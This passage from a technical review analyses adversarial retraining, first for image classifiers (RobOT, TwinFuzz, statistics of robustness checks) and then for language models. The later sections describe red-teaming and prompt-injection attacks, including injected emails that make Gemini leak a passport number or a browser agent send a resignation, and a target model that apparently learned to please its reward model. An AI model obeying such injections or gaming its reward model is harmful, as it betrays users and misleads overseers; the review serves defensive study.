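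So far, the clearest remedy is more data. For *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), researchers added images from a generative model to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, trained for 400 epochs, and chose the best epoch by PGD accuracy on a validation set. These are the results under AutoAttack:

| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy at best epoch | At the last epoch |
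|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |

With 500,000 extra images, the best epoch came almost at the end of training, and stopping early made no difference. RobOT's loop also enlarges the training set, but its cases are small changes to existing seeds, not new photographs, so they probably protect much less against robust overfitting. Ordinary image augmentation, which also reuses existing photographs, has mostly failed to prevent it.

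A different training objective may also help. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA-AT, a bilevel method in which the attack and the training optimise different objectives. Its final network was about as robust as its best one, so an engineer who uses it has less to lose by stopping late. Its best network was only comparable to the best ones from the usual methods.

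Pan's collapse is a separate problem from robust overfitting because it happens within one epoch instead of over dozens. In that experiment, ten-step PGD accuracy on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next, and no measurement taken once per epoch gave a reliable warning. Pan's remedy is to keep training and check for a collapse after each epoch. If validation accuracy under ten-step PGD has fallen more than a set amount below its best so far, a program replaces the weights with their running average, which changes slowly and had stayed robust through the collapse. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs with Pan's base method collapsed without this safeguard, and none did with it.

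An engineer could similarly restore the saved weights from the best round of RobOT's loop. Either way, the robustness check must use a stronger attack than training does. In Pan's experiment, neither FGSM nor three-step PGD revealed the collapse. RobOT's validation set, which mixes FGSM and PGD examples, would have revealed only part of it.

### How large a gain has to be

Even with a perfect attack, the measured robust accuracy depends on which images happen to be in the validation set. If the true robust accuracy is $p$ and the engineer tests $n$ randomly chosen images, the standard error is

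$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a 50% score is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.5 with 10,000. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a score of 50% on 1,000 images is compatible with a true value from roughly 47% to 53%.

A comparison between two rounds includes the sampling error of both. If the engineer draws a new sample of 1,000 images each round, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so a two-point gain may be due to chance. For a one-point gain to equal two standard errors, each sample would need 20,000 images, but CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images.

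Using the same images in both rounds helps a good deal, because most of them give the same result twice and cancel out. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the new network gets right under attack, and $c$ the number that only the old one does. The gain is $(b - c)/n$, with a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the new network resists the attack on 60 where the old one failed, and fails on 40 where the old one resisted it. Robust accuracy has risen by two points with a standard error of 1.0, so the gain is probably real, though the evidence is borderline. If the network gains 30 images and loses 20, the rise is one point with a standard error of 0.7, which isn't enough to tell whether the gain is real. The attack's random starting points should also be the same in both rounds, or they will add noise.

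A small validation set can be good enough for some decisions. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose when to stop. The checkpoint they chose had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint. Overfitting lowered robust accuracy by several points, so 1,000 images were enough to avoid that loss, and they're more than enough to detect a collapse like Pan's. They're too few to show whether the sixth round of retraining was half a point better than the fifth.

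A stopping rule based only on the latest round can end training while small, real gains are still adding up. Five rounds that each add half a percentage point raise robust accuracy by 2.5 points, but such a rule would probably stop after the first or second. The engineer should compare the current network with the one from three or four rounds earlier, and decide beforehand how large a gain over those rounds would justify the computation.

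These formulas account only for the choice of images. Retraining the same network with a different random seed also changes the result slightly, so testing whether a method has stopped helping in general, and not just for one network, requires repeating the whole loop several times with different seeds.

### Checking the target and the final test

RobOT's loop stops at the first round in which robust accuracy reaches the target $r$, so a lucky measurement can end it too early. Suppose the target is 50% and the network's true robust accuracy stays at 48%. With 1,000 new images per round, each measurement has about a 10% chance of reaching 50%. Over five rounds, there is about a 42% chance that at least one measurement reaches the target and the loop returns a network that fails the requirement. If all five rounds use the same images, the measurement errors are correlated and the chance is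 lower, but a validation set that happens to be too easy stays too easy in every round.

Choosing the best of many checkpoints has the same effect. If ten networks all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and the engineer measures each on a different sample of 1,000 images, the highest score will average about 52.4%. Yan and colleagues chose their checkpoints using a small validation subset, and acknowledge that their results may contain this selection bias.

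The engineer therefore needs three separate groups of original images. The first supplies the training data and the seeds for test cases. The engineer uses the second to make all the decisions along the way, including which weights to keep and when to stop. The third stays untouched until the end, when the engineer uses it to test the chosen network once, with the strongest attack that the available compute allows, and reports the result. Rice and colleagues warn that using the test set to decide when to stop leaks information about it, and urge researchers to use validation sets. RobOT's algorithm takes only training data and one validation set as input, so anyone who implements it has to add the final test.

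Whether the network is robust enough then depends on the requirement, which Jingyi Wang and colleagues leave to the user. The requirement should specify an attack, a budget and a percentage, and the network's score should exceed that percentage by more than the sampling error. With 10,000 test images and a requirement of 50%, that means a score of about 51%. Wang and colleagues also suggest that users could adjust the requirement during the process. Raising it does no harm, but a user who lowers it after seeing the scores can make almost any network pass. If the network fails the final test and the engineer retrains it, the next final test needs new images, because the old ones have influenced a decision.

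## How much robustness image classifiers have gained

Jingyi Wang and colleagues tested RobOT on four image datasets. Their networks were small even for 2021. They used LeNet-5, a 1990s design, for three of the datasets and the 20-layer ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Training images | Network | Clean accuracy before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | LeNet-5 | 99.0% |
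| Clothing | 60,000 | LeNet-5 | 90.7% |
| House numbers | 73,257 | LeNet-5 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | ResNet-20 | 90.4% |

RobOT's gains come from its mixed validation set of FGSM and PGD examples, so they may overstate the real improvement.

### Choosing cases by first-order loss

Jingyi Wang and colleagues built four pools of test cases, one from FGSM and PGD together and one each from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT. They selected between 1% and 10% of the cases in each pool, using bi-end selection, k-multisection or DeepGini, and continued training the original network with those cases added. The comparison of the three rules is fair because they used each rule to select the same number of cases from the same pool and trained every network for the same number of extra epochs.

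All three rules made the networks more robust. The two rules based on first-order loss (FOL) beat DeepGini in all but one comparison. For the four pools, their average improvement was 30.48%, 84.62%, 54.91% and 35.92% larger than DeepGini's. These percentages are relative, so if DeepGini raised robust accuracy by 20 percentage points, a 50% larger improvement would be 30 points.

The gain in robustness also depended on the source of the cases. Retraining on ADAPT's cases raised robustness by 53.39 points on average, compared with 48.36 for DeepXplore's and 31.18 for DLFuzz's. On the digits, clothing and house numbers, cases from FGSM and PGD often did better than all three, as expected, since the validation examples came from the same two attacks. The large gains from cases designed to activate neurons are more surprising, but the original networks had only had ordinary training, and a network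 with almost no robustness may benefit from training on nearly any kind of altered image.

### The headline figures

The abstract of *RobOT* reports a 67.02% increase in robustness, "50.65% higher" than DeepGini's. Jingyi Wang and colleagues don't show either calculation, but their other results are enough to reconstruct the first.

The clue is the drop in accuracy when they tested networks retrained on FGSM and PGD cases on the coverage tools' cases instead. Averaging the two FOL rules over the four datasets and adding back the reported fall gives the same number each time:

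| Cases made by | Average accuracy | Reported fall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 48.38 | 18.64 | 67.02 |
| DLFuzz | 40.61 | 26.41 | 67.02 |
| ADAPT | 43.93 | 23.09 | 67.02 |

So 67.02% is almost certainly the average score that networks retrained on FGSM and PGD cases chosen by the FOL rules achieved on the FGSM and PGD validation set. If that score is an accuracy, it equals the increase only if the original networks got every validation example wrong. That would be true if the set contained only examples that had already fooled them, but then 67.02% measures accuracy on stored cases. Otherwise, the abstract reports a final accuracy as an increase, and the real gain was smaller.

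The 50.65% must be a relative figure. If it meant percentage points, DeepGini's networks would have averaged only 16.4% on the validation set. Yet they averaged between 32% and 37% on the coverage tools' cases, which were much harder than the validation set for the networks retrained with FOL. The figure most likely comes from averaging the four advantages over DeepGini, but that average is 51.48%, so Jingyi Wang and colleagues must have averaged differently or used slightly different results.

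The two figures also seem to describe different experiments. The 67.02% comes only from FGSM and PGD cases, while the 50.65% appears to cover all four pools. If the paper lists the four advantages in the same order as it introduces the pools, the advantage for FGSM and PGD cases is 30.48%. DeepGini's networks would then have scored about 51%, and choosing by FOL would have added about 16 points, which is substantial but much less than a reader of the abstract might expect.

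### Results on the coverage tools' cases

The advantage over DeepGini also held on the coverage tools' cases. These are the accuracies for each selection rule, averaged over the cases from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT:

| Images | Bi-end | K-multisection | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 81.7% | 77.0% | 69.9% |
| Clothing | 46.8% | 43.6% | 31.1% |
| House numbers | 31.9% | 33.9% | 23.9% |
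| CIFAR-10 | 22.0% | 17.6% | 11.4% |

Both FOL rules beat DeepGini for every combination of dataset and tool. Bi-end did better than k-multisection except on house numbers, where k-multisection was ahead for all three tools. Jingyi Wang and colleagues give no accuracy for the original networks on these cases, so the results show which rule worked best but not how much any rule improved accuracy.

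### FOL-Fuzz against ADAPT

To compare generators, Jingyi Wang and colleagues ran FOL-Fuzz and ADAPT for 5, 10 and 20 minutes on each dataset and retrained the original network on everything each tool had produced. The gains after 20 minutes, in percentage points, were:

| Images | FOL-Fuzz cases | Gain | ADAPT cases | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 7,226 | 68.0 | 8,943 | 54.4 |
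| Clothing | 18,527 | 69.0 | 21,872 | 27.2 |
| House numbers | 24,864 | 40.0 | 33,692 | 34.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,050 | 27.4 | 6,947 | 20.5 |
| Average | 13,667 | 51.1 | 17,864 | 34.2 |

FOL-Fuzz improved robustness more than the other method on every dataset, and it used fewer test cases. But more than half of its average lead comes from the clothing images. Without them, its average gain is 45.1 points, compared with 36.5 for the other method, and its lead falls from 17 points to 9.

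On CIFAR-10, FOL-Fuzz's lead over ADAPT in robustness gain grew from 1.6 points after 5 minutes to 4.0 after 10 and 6.8 after 20. Between 5 and 20 minutes, FOL-Fuzz's gain rose by 8.7 points and ADAPT's by only 3.5. ADAPT may have improved less because most of its later cases resembled its earlier ones. Both tools were still improving after 20 minutes.

ADAPT's settings may explain part of the difference. Jingyi Wang and colleagues gave it 10 seconds per seed, or 20 on CIFAR-10, and report using the same settings in this comparison. Unless it worked on several seeds at once, ADAPT could process at most 120 seeds in 20 minutes, or 60 on CIFAR-10. Its 33,692 house-number cases would then be about 280 variants of each seed. They don't report how many seeds FOL-Fuzz used, but it allows only three mutations for each image it takes from its list, so it may have covered many more seeds. If so, its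 advantage could come from using more seeds and not from FOL. Running ADAPT with one second per seed would be an easy test.

The comparison also leaves out plain PGD. In the selection experiment, networks retrained on FGSM and PGD cases averaged 67% on the validation set. Both attacks are simpler than a fuzzer, and an engineer with 20 minutes to generate cases would want to know whether FOL-Fuzz beats them.

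Retraining had little effect on clean accuracy. After retraining with 10% of the FGSM and PGD cases, clean accuracy fell by 0.07 percentage points on both the digits and the clothing images, by 0.26 on CIFAR-10 and by 1.71 on house numbers. The retrained house-number classifier misclassified about 13 in 100 ordinary images, up from about 11.

In QuoTe, the journal extension of RobOT, Chen and colleagues report gains in robustness and fairness with various network architectures. Six of QuoTe's seven authors had worked on RobOT, so its results broaden the evidence but are not an independent check.

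### TwinFuzz's starting point and its three attacks

RobOT's original networks were trained without adversarial examples, but Dai and colleagues trained TwinFuzz's starting networks on data that included them, made by attacking 20% of each training set with FGSM and PGD. They then fine-tuned these networks on test cases from DeepXplore, DLFuzz, ADAPT, RobOT or TwinFuzz. Each tool started from the same adversarial images and supplied test cases equal in number to 10% of the training set.

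The main comparison covers eleven pairings of dataset and network. They range from LeNet-4 on handwritten digits to two vision transformers, a newer type of network, on ImageNet. Dai and colleagues measured robust accuracy under three attacks:

- BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without the random starting point.
- MIM adds momentum, which means that each step follows a running combination of the current and earlier gradients. A single misleading gradient is then less likely to send the attack in the wrong direction.
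- DeepFool treats the network as linear near the image, estimates the distance to each decision boundary, and steps just across the nearest one. If the correct label leads by 2 and that lead shrinks by 4 for each unit of distance, the step has a length of 0.5. It repeats this until the label changes.

Dai and colleagues don't state a perturbation budget for any of the attacks. The omission matters most for DeepFool, which in its standard form has no budget and continues until it succeeds. If run afresh on the network being tested, it would therefore fool almost any network, however robust, on nearly every image. Their robust accuracies are well above zero, which implies that they limited the attack in some way or tested on stored adversarial images. One of the digit classifiers kept 90.1% accuracy under BIM before fine-tuning but only 12.5% under DeepFool, which suggests that DeepFool was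 free to make larger changes.

### TwinFuzz's results and the missing control

Averaged over the eleven pairings, robust accuracy was as follows:

| Fine-tuned on cases from | DeepFool | BIM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.6% | 48.1% | 45.5% |
| DeepXplore | 24.5% | 24.3% | 23.8% |
| DLFuzz | 25.8% | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| ADAPT | 34.8% | 41.5% | 39.9% |
| RobOT | 46.9% | 54.8% | 53.5% |
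| TwinFuzz | 65.8% | 66.3% | 67.0% |

These tests used the same attack that produced the initial images. TwinFuzz improved robustness over the starting networks by 37.2 points under DeepFool, 18.2 under BIM and 21.5 under MIM, compared with 18.3, 6.7 and 8.0 for RobOT.

The averages conceal large differences between datasets. These are the results under BIM:

| Images | Networks | No fine-tuning | RobOT | TwinFuzz |
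|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 87.8% | 89.2% | 90.9% |
| Clothing | 2 | 73.0% | 76.1% | 81.9% |
| House numbers | 2 | 35.4% | 48.0% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 19.7% | 29.8% | 45.3% |
| ImageNet | 2 | 39.0% | 43.7% | 51.3% |

The networks trained on the digits had little robustness left to gain. Most of the average improvement came from house numbers and CIFAR-10, where the starting networks had low robust accuracy even though they had already been trained on adversarial examples.

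Fine-tuning on cases from the coverage tools often made networks much less robust. DeepXplore's cases halved average robust accuracy under BIM. On house numbers, one network's robust accuracy fell from 32.7% to 1.5% with DeepXplore's cases and to 1.4% with DLFuzz's. Dai and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is an unreliable guide to robustness and may produce harmful gradients.

The same tools had raised robustness by 31 to 53 points in RobOT's experiments. The networks' initial robustness may explain the difference. RobOT's networks had little to lose, whereas an adversarially trained network can lose its robustness during fine-tuning if the new data doesn't continue the adversarial training.

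Dai and colleagues report no control given the same amount of further training on ordinary PGD or BIM examples. Such a control might have become much more robust, since only 20% of the original training data was adversarial. They also describe the final step as fine-tuning "with the adversarial learning", which could mean that it generates new adversarial examples as well as using the stored cases. If so, some of the gain comes from the new examples.

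The missing control affects the comparison with the starting networks more than the comparison between tools. More training alone could explain much of what both tools' networks gained over the starting networks. But RobOT and TwinFuzz began with the same images and supplied the same number of cases, so more training shouldn't explain why TwinFuzz's networks scored higher than RobOT's, by 18.9 points under DeepFool, 11.5 under BIM and 13.5 under MIM.

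Dai and colleagues also removed parts of TwinFuzz one at a time, as a test of what each part contributes:

| Version of TwinFuzz | DeepFool | BIM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 65.8% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Without the image-similarity filter | 46.6% | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| Without the agreement filter | 46.9% | 55.0% | 53.0% |
| Without the entropy and cross-entropy terms | 49.2% | 51.4% | 51.7% |

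Removing any one of TwinFuzz's three parts brings robust accuracy back to roughly RobOT's level. Under DeepFool, the drops from removing each part add up to 54.7 points, but the whole gain was only 37.2, so the parts' contributions can't be independent. Most of TwinFuzz's advantage over RobOT seems to depend on having all three.

The loss from removing the image-similarity filter was larger under DeepFool than under BIM or MIM, which is hard to explain. DeepFool's changes are usually small, so its images should mostly pass the filter, and removing it should make little difference. Knowing how many images the filter removed for each attack would help to explain this, but Dai and colleagues don't report it.

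TwinFuzz reduced clean accuracy only slightly. The largest loss, including the effect of the initial adversarial training, was 1.6 points, for the smaller vision transformer. But the three CIFAR-10 networks had a clean accuracy of only 76% to 78% before any adversarial training, compared with 90% for the small network in RobOT's experiments, so better-trained networks might have responded differently.

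### Other attacks and unfamiliar images

Dai and colleagues then tested networks with a different attack from the one that supplied the initial images. The starting networks' accuracies come from the main comparison.

| Initial images from | Tested with | No fine-tuning | RobOT | TwinFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | DeepFool | 28.6% | 36.2% | 53.6% |
| DeepFool | BIM | 48.1% | 47.7% | 60.7% |
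| DeepFool | MIM | 45.5% | 47.0% | 59.8% |

TwinFuzz kept about two-thirds of its gain in each of the three tests. RobOT kept less than half of its gain when tested with DeepFool and almost none with MIM. With BIM, its networks scored slightly lower than before fine-tuning.

This is TwinFuzz's best evidence that the networks' robustness extends beyond a single attack. However, the last two rows of the table are nearly the same test, because MIM is a variant of BIM. All three attacks also use gradients, so gradient masking could have defeated them all, and Dai and colleagues did not run AutoAttack to rule this out.

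The gains were much smaller on PACS, a dataset that shows the same kinds of object in four styles. Dai and colleagues trained two networks on photographs, cartoons and sketches, attacking only 10% of the images, and tested the networks on art paintings.

| Network and method | DeepFool | BIM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no fine-tuning | 31.4% | 22.0% | 13.7% |
| ResNet-50, RobOT | 32.3% | 20.7% | 16.3% |
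| ResNet-50, TwinFuzz | 33.9% | 22.4% | 17.4% |
| ResNet-50-v2, no fine-tuning | 43.3% | 10.9% | 14.9% |
| ResNet-50-v2, RobOT | 43.8% | 9.3% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50-v2, TwinFuzz | 45.3% | 12.1% | 17.4% |

TwinFuzz gained 0.4 to 3.7 points. With 2,000 test images, each accuracy would have a standard error of about one point, so the smallest gains could easily be due to chance. RobOT lowered robust accuracy under BIM for both networks. Robustness learned on one style of picture therefore carried over only slightly to another, at least with such a small share of adversarial images in the initial training.

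### Independent checks

Dai and colleagues' comparison is also the clearest independent test of RobOT. Networks retrained on RobOT's cases were again more robust than those retrained on ADAPT's, this time by 12 to 14 points. Both tools supplied the same number of cases in this comparison, so the advantage does not depend on the 20-minute limit. But RobOT's gain over the starting networks was much smaller than in 2021, and most of that gain disappeared when the attack changed.

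The two experiments used different networks, training and attacks, so the smaller gains don't show that the 2021 measurements were wrong. Dai and colleagues were also testing RobOT as a rival to their own tool, so they had little reason to tune it carefully. Nobody seems to have repeated RobOT's original selection experiment with new attacks on each retrained network, or to have tested TwinFuzz independently.

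### Full adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training has a much stronger record of public testing. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024, at the usual L∞ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

A WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 ranks first, with an accuracy of about 74% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it in first place in June 2026.

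*Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces several other entries from a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard. They include a WideResNet-70-16 with 66.1% robust accuracy and 88.7% clean accuracy, and a smaller WideResNet-28-10 with 63.9% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. Robust and clean accuracy therefore don't always rise together, even among strong networks.

Medium-sized networks score much lower than those at the top of the leaderboard. Lin trained a PreactResNet-18, a common network of this size, with ten-step PGD and measured 47.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is a more realistic comparison for an engineer with modest computing power.

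These scores are not directly comparable with RobOT's gain of 27.4 points on CIFAR-10, because RobOT's budget was only about 2.6 on the same scale and robust accuracy depends heavily on the budget. In Lin's experiments with ten-step PGD training, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.0% at a budget of 8 to 33.3% at 12, 22.3% at 16 and 11.5% at 32.

The choice of attack matters as well. For one adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 with an add-on defence, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports these accuracies at a budget of 8:

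| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 86.4% |
| FGSM | 60.4% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 52.7% |
| C&W | 52.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 51.1% |
| AutoAttack | 48.1% |

This network would score 56.6% on an equal mixture of FGSM and 20-step PGD examples, similar to RobOT's validation set, which is 8.5 points above its accuracy under AutoAttack. Smaller changes to the test also affect the result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports accuracies about half a point above the leaderboard's after leaving out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and using only a quarter of the test images.

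The networks differ just as much in size and training data. A WideResNet-70-16 has roughly a thousand times as many parameters as RobOT's ResNet-20, and many of the best networks were trained on extra images in addition to CIFAR-10. A small network retrained with RobOT could not be expected to match them even under identical attacks.

Resisting changes of 2.6 per pixel is easier for a network than resisting changes of 8, so it should also reduce accuracy on ordinary images less. RobOT's small loss of clean accuracy therefore doesn't show that retraining gives a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy than adversarial training does.

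TwinFuzz's results are even harder to compare. Its CIFAR-10 networks averaged 45.3% accuracy under BIM, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured under 20-step PGD in 2017. But the two results may not represent similar robustness, because TwinFuzz's attack budget is unknown.

A fair comparison of retraining and adversarial training would use the same architecture and computing time for both. An experimenter could train one ResNet-20 normally and then retrain it with RobOT or TwinFuzz, and train another with PGD examples throughout. Running AutoAttack on both networks at budgets of 2.6 and 8 would show which was more robust at each. Neither Jingyi Wang and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues tested a fully adversarially trained network, so it remains unknown whether carefully chosen test cases can replace any of the computation that adversarial training requires.

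## Retraining language models on generated attacks

Developers can retrain a language model in the same cycle as an image classifier, with a person, a search program or another language model as the attacker. They usually measure progress by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour.

### What does not carry over from images

An attacker can brighten a pixel by as little as 0.01, but words can't be changed gradually. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers. The loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers, but a small step along it usually ends at a point that matches no token. First-order loss could therefore predict a rise in loss that no real text produces. Attackers instead try substitutions or have a language model rewrite the text.

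Researchers also have no agreed perturbation budget for text. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. In practice, the limit on an attack is effort, which researchers count in minutes, queries or attempts. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker with 64 attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts.

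The correct response is also a matter of judgement. People can disagree about whether an answer to a question about drugs is harmful, evasive or sensibly cautious, whereas an image of a 7 is still a 7 after a small change. Researchers ask people to rate responses, use a second model trained to predict those ratings, or use only attacks whose success a program can check.

### Minutes per failure

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used human attackers in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained a classifier to block any sentence that continued a story by describing an injury to a character, then collected failures in three rounds. Contractors wrote the first set by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased these for the second, and contractors produced the third by rewriting passages with a tool that suggested substitutions and highlighted the most influential words. An example counted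 as a failure if a person judged that it described an injury and the classifier scored it below 0.05. Ziegler and colleagues did not rank the failures to choose which to train on.

For each failure they added, they removed one ordinary example, so every classifier trained on 166,210 examples. This rules out extra data as an explanation for the gain. They then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a new failure (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

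| Contractors worked | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The time it takes to find a failure is a good measure for text because it needs no perturbation budget and comes from new attacks on the current model. But it depends on the attackers' skill and tools. Contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes to fool the retrained classifier, not much longer than the 20 minutes they needed to fool the original without the tool. The researchers found more blatant failures than the contractors did. Even at 44 minutes per failure, ten people could find more than 100 in an eight-hour day. However, failures tended to be milder for classifiers with more adversarial training. This is based on average scores from one researcher, who rated ten failures per classifier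 from 1 to 10 for how severe and how likely the injury was, without knowing which classifier each had fooled.

Retraining did not visibly worsen performance on ordinary text. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries and blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. Because the original classifier missed so few injuries, this test could not have revealed the improvement either. Ziegler and colleagues describe no stopping rule, but developers could stop when further rounds no longer increase the time needed to find each failure.

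### MART and the shortage of successful attacks

Paying people to write attacks is slow and expensive. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human writers with an attacker model trained alongside the target. Both models started from the same 65-billion-parameter language model. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, and two reward models trained to imitate human ratings scored the target's responses for safety and helpfulness.

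Ge and colleagues trained the attacker on prompts that drew unsafe responses from the target. They trained the target on its own responses that scored well for both safety and helpfulness. The target therefore learned mostly from attacks it could already handle, whereas an image classifier is retrained on inputs it misclassified. In the first round, when good responses were scarce, they obtained more by adding a safety instruction to the prompts.

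These are the percentages of responses that the safety reward model judged unsafe:

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same source | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Prompts from another developer | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| New attacks in each round | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

In round 2, the target did better on both fixed sets while the new attacks became slightly more successful. The later fall in the last row is harder to interpret, because both models were changing. The target may have become more robust, or the attacker may have stopped finding new kinds of attack.

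Ge and colleagues stopped after round 4 because too few attacks succeeded to provide training data for another round. The stopping point therefore reflects the limits of this attacker, and they expect further progress to require people or other attack methods.

The same reward model selected the training data and measured the result. On the held-out prompts, violations fell by 85% according to the reward model, but by only about 54%, from 17.2% to 8.0%, according to human raters. Before training, the reward model flagged nearly twice as many violations as the raters did, and afterwards it flagged fewer. The target model had probably learned in part to score well with the reward model. The target's helpfulness fell by 3% to 4% between rounds 1 and 4 on one set of ordinary prompts and hardly changed on another.

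Ge and colleagues also trained targets on attacks from other generators, including a gradient-based method that adds a string of odd-looking text to a harmful request. This method was the most successful attack in the first round, but it lost much of its effect after one round of training, and training on it did little to make the target safer on naturally worded prompts. Image classifiers trained on FGSM with a large budget had a similar weakness.

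### Gemini under stored and new attacks

Much of the work since 2025 concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while doing a task for a user. A program can often check whether such an attack succeeded, so scoring these attacks requires less judgement.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested and retrained its Gemini models. In the reported scenarios, the attacker wants the model to send out private information, such as a passport number. An attack succeeds only if the model calls the right function with the right data. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the researchers score each injected text by the share of held-out conversations in which it works.

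Google DeepMind researchers used three automated search methods to find prompt injections that worked against Gemini 2.0, and a fourth method to turn these into thousands more. Only successful injections went into the training data. To obtain good responses, they added a warning to the prompt and kept the answers in which the model did the user's task and ignored the injection. They trained Gemini 2.5 on this data and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes instead of giving it answers to copy.

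On 1,799 stored prompts, the attack success rate was 92% for Gemini 2.0 and 18% for Gemini 2.5. The researchers then reran the three search methods directly against Gemini 2.5. Training had covered the email function but not the calendar function.

| Search method | Email, 2.0 | Email, 2.5 | Calendar, 2.0 | Calendar, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting, keeping the best versions | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
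| Rewriting with advice from a critic model | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Adding random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%, a drop of 47 percentage points that Shi and colleagues report as a "47% reduction". The improvement was largest against random tokens and smallest against natural-sounding text. On the calendar task, the strongest method still succeeded in 94.6% of conversations, with half as many queries as it had needed against Gemini 2.0. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models without retraining them and found a similar gap. Fixed injections succeeded at most 4% of the time, while adapted ones succeeded 31% to 95% of the time.

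However, when Shi and colleagues tested eight add-on defences for Gemini 2.0, stored attacks beat new ones in 8 of 24 comparisons. The researchers suspect that some defences make new attacks harder to find without making the model more robust, much as gradient masking does in image classifiers. Language models therefore also need testing with both stored and new attacks.

Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 differ in much more than this training, so the table doesn't isolate the training's effect. The right control would have been a version of Gemini 2.5 trained without the adversarial data. Shi and colleagues think the newer model's greater capability may have made it more vulnerable to natural-language attacks, in which case the training helped more than the measured difference between the models. But they used the same search methods for training and testing, so robustness to methods not used in training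 could be lower.

They report no noticeable loss of usefulness. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences, though this comparison lacks the same control.

Adding a warning not to reveal private information is much simpler than retraining, and it worked better on the calendar task. It cut the strongest attack's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, without any retraining, and from 94.6% to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning may work less well in more complex situations, and that users sometimes want a model to share private data. They recommend combining training with other defences, but do not say when training should stop.

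### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a stronger attacker against a browser agent, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. Before settling on an injection, the attacker can try it in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. It found attacks that take dozens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, an injected email made the agent send the user's resignation instead of writing an out-of-office reply.

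OpenAI then trains the agent against this attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed, so the attacks are scored by their difficulty for the current model. The process has no end point because OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. The account gives no attack success rates before or after training and no measurements of usefulness, so it doesn't show how well the method works.

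*GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI included attacks from an automated attacker in the training of GPT-5.6, then used the same attacker to compare it with other models. The score is the average success rate over many attempts. OpenAI had trained models on attacks from earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2, so comparing GPT-5.6 with a recent model may understate the total effect of this training.

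*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training the attacker against a frozen defender and training the defender against a frozen attacker, for a fixed number of rounds. A safety classifier scores each response. The defender's reward $R_D$ is the sum of two parts, one for giving a safe response and one for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward is $-R_D$ plus a bonus for using the right format.

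For each attack, the defender writes $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the algorithm compares each with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

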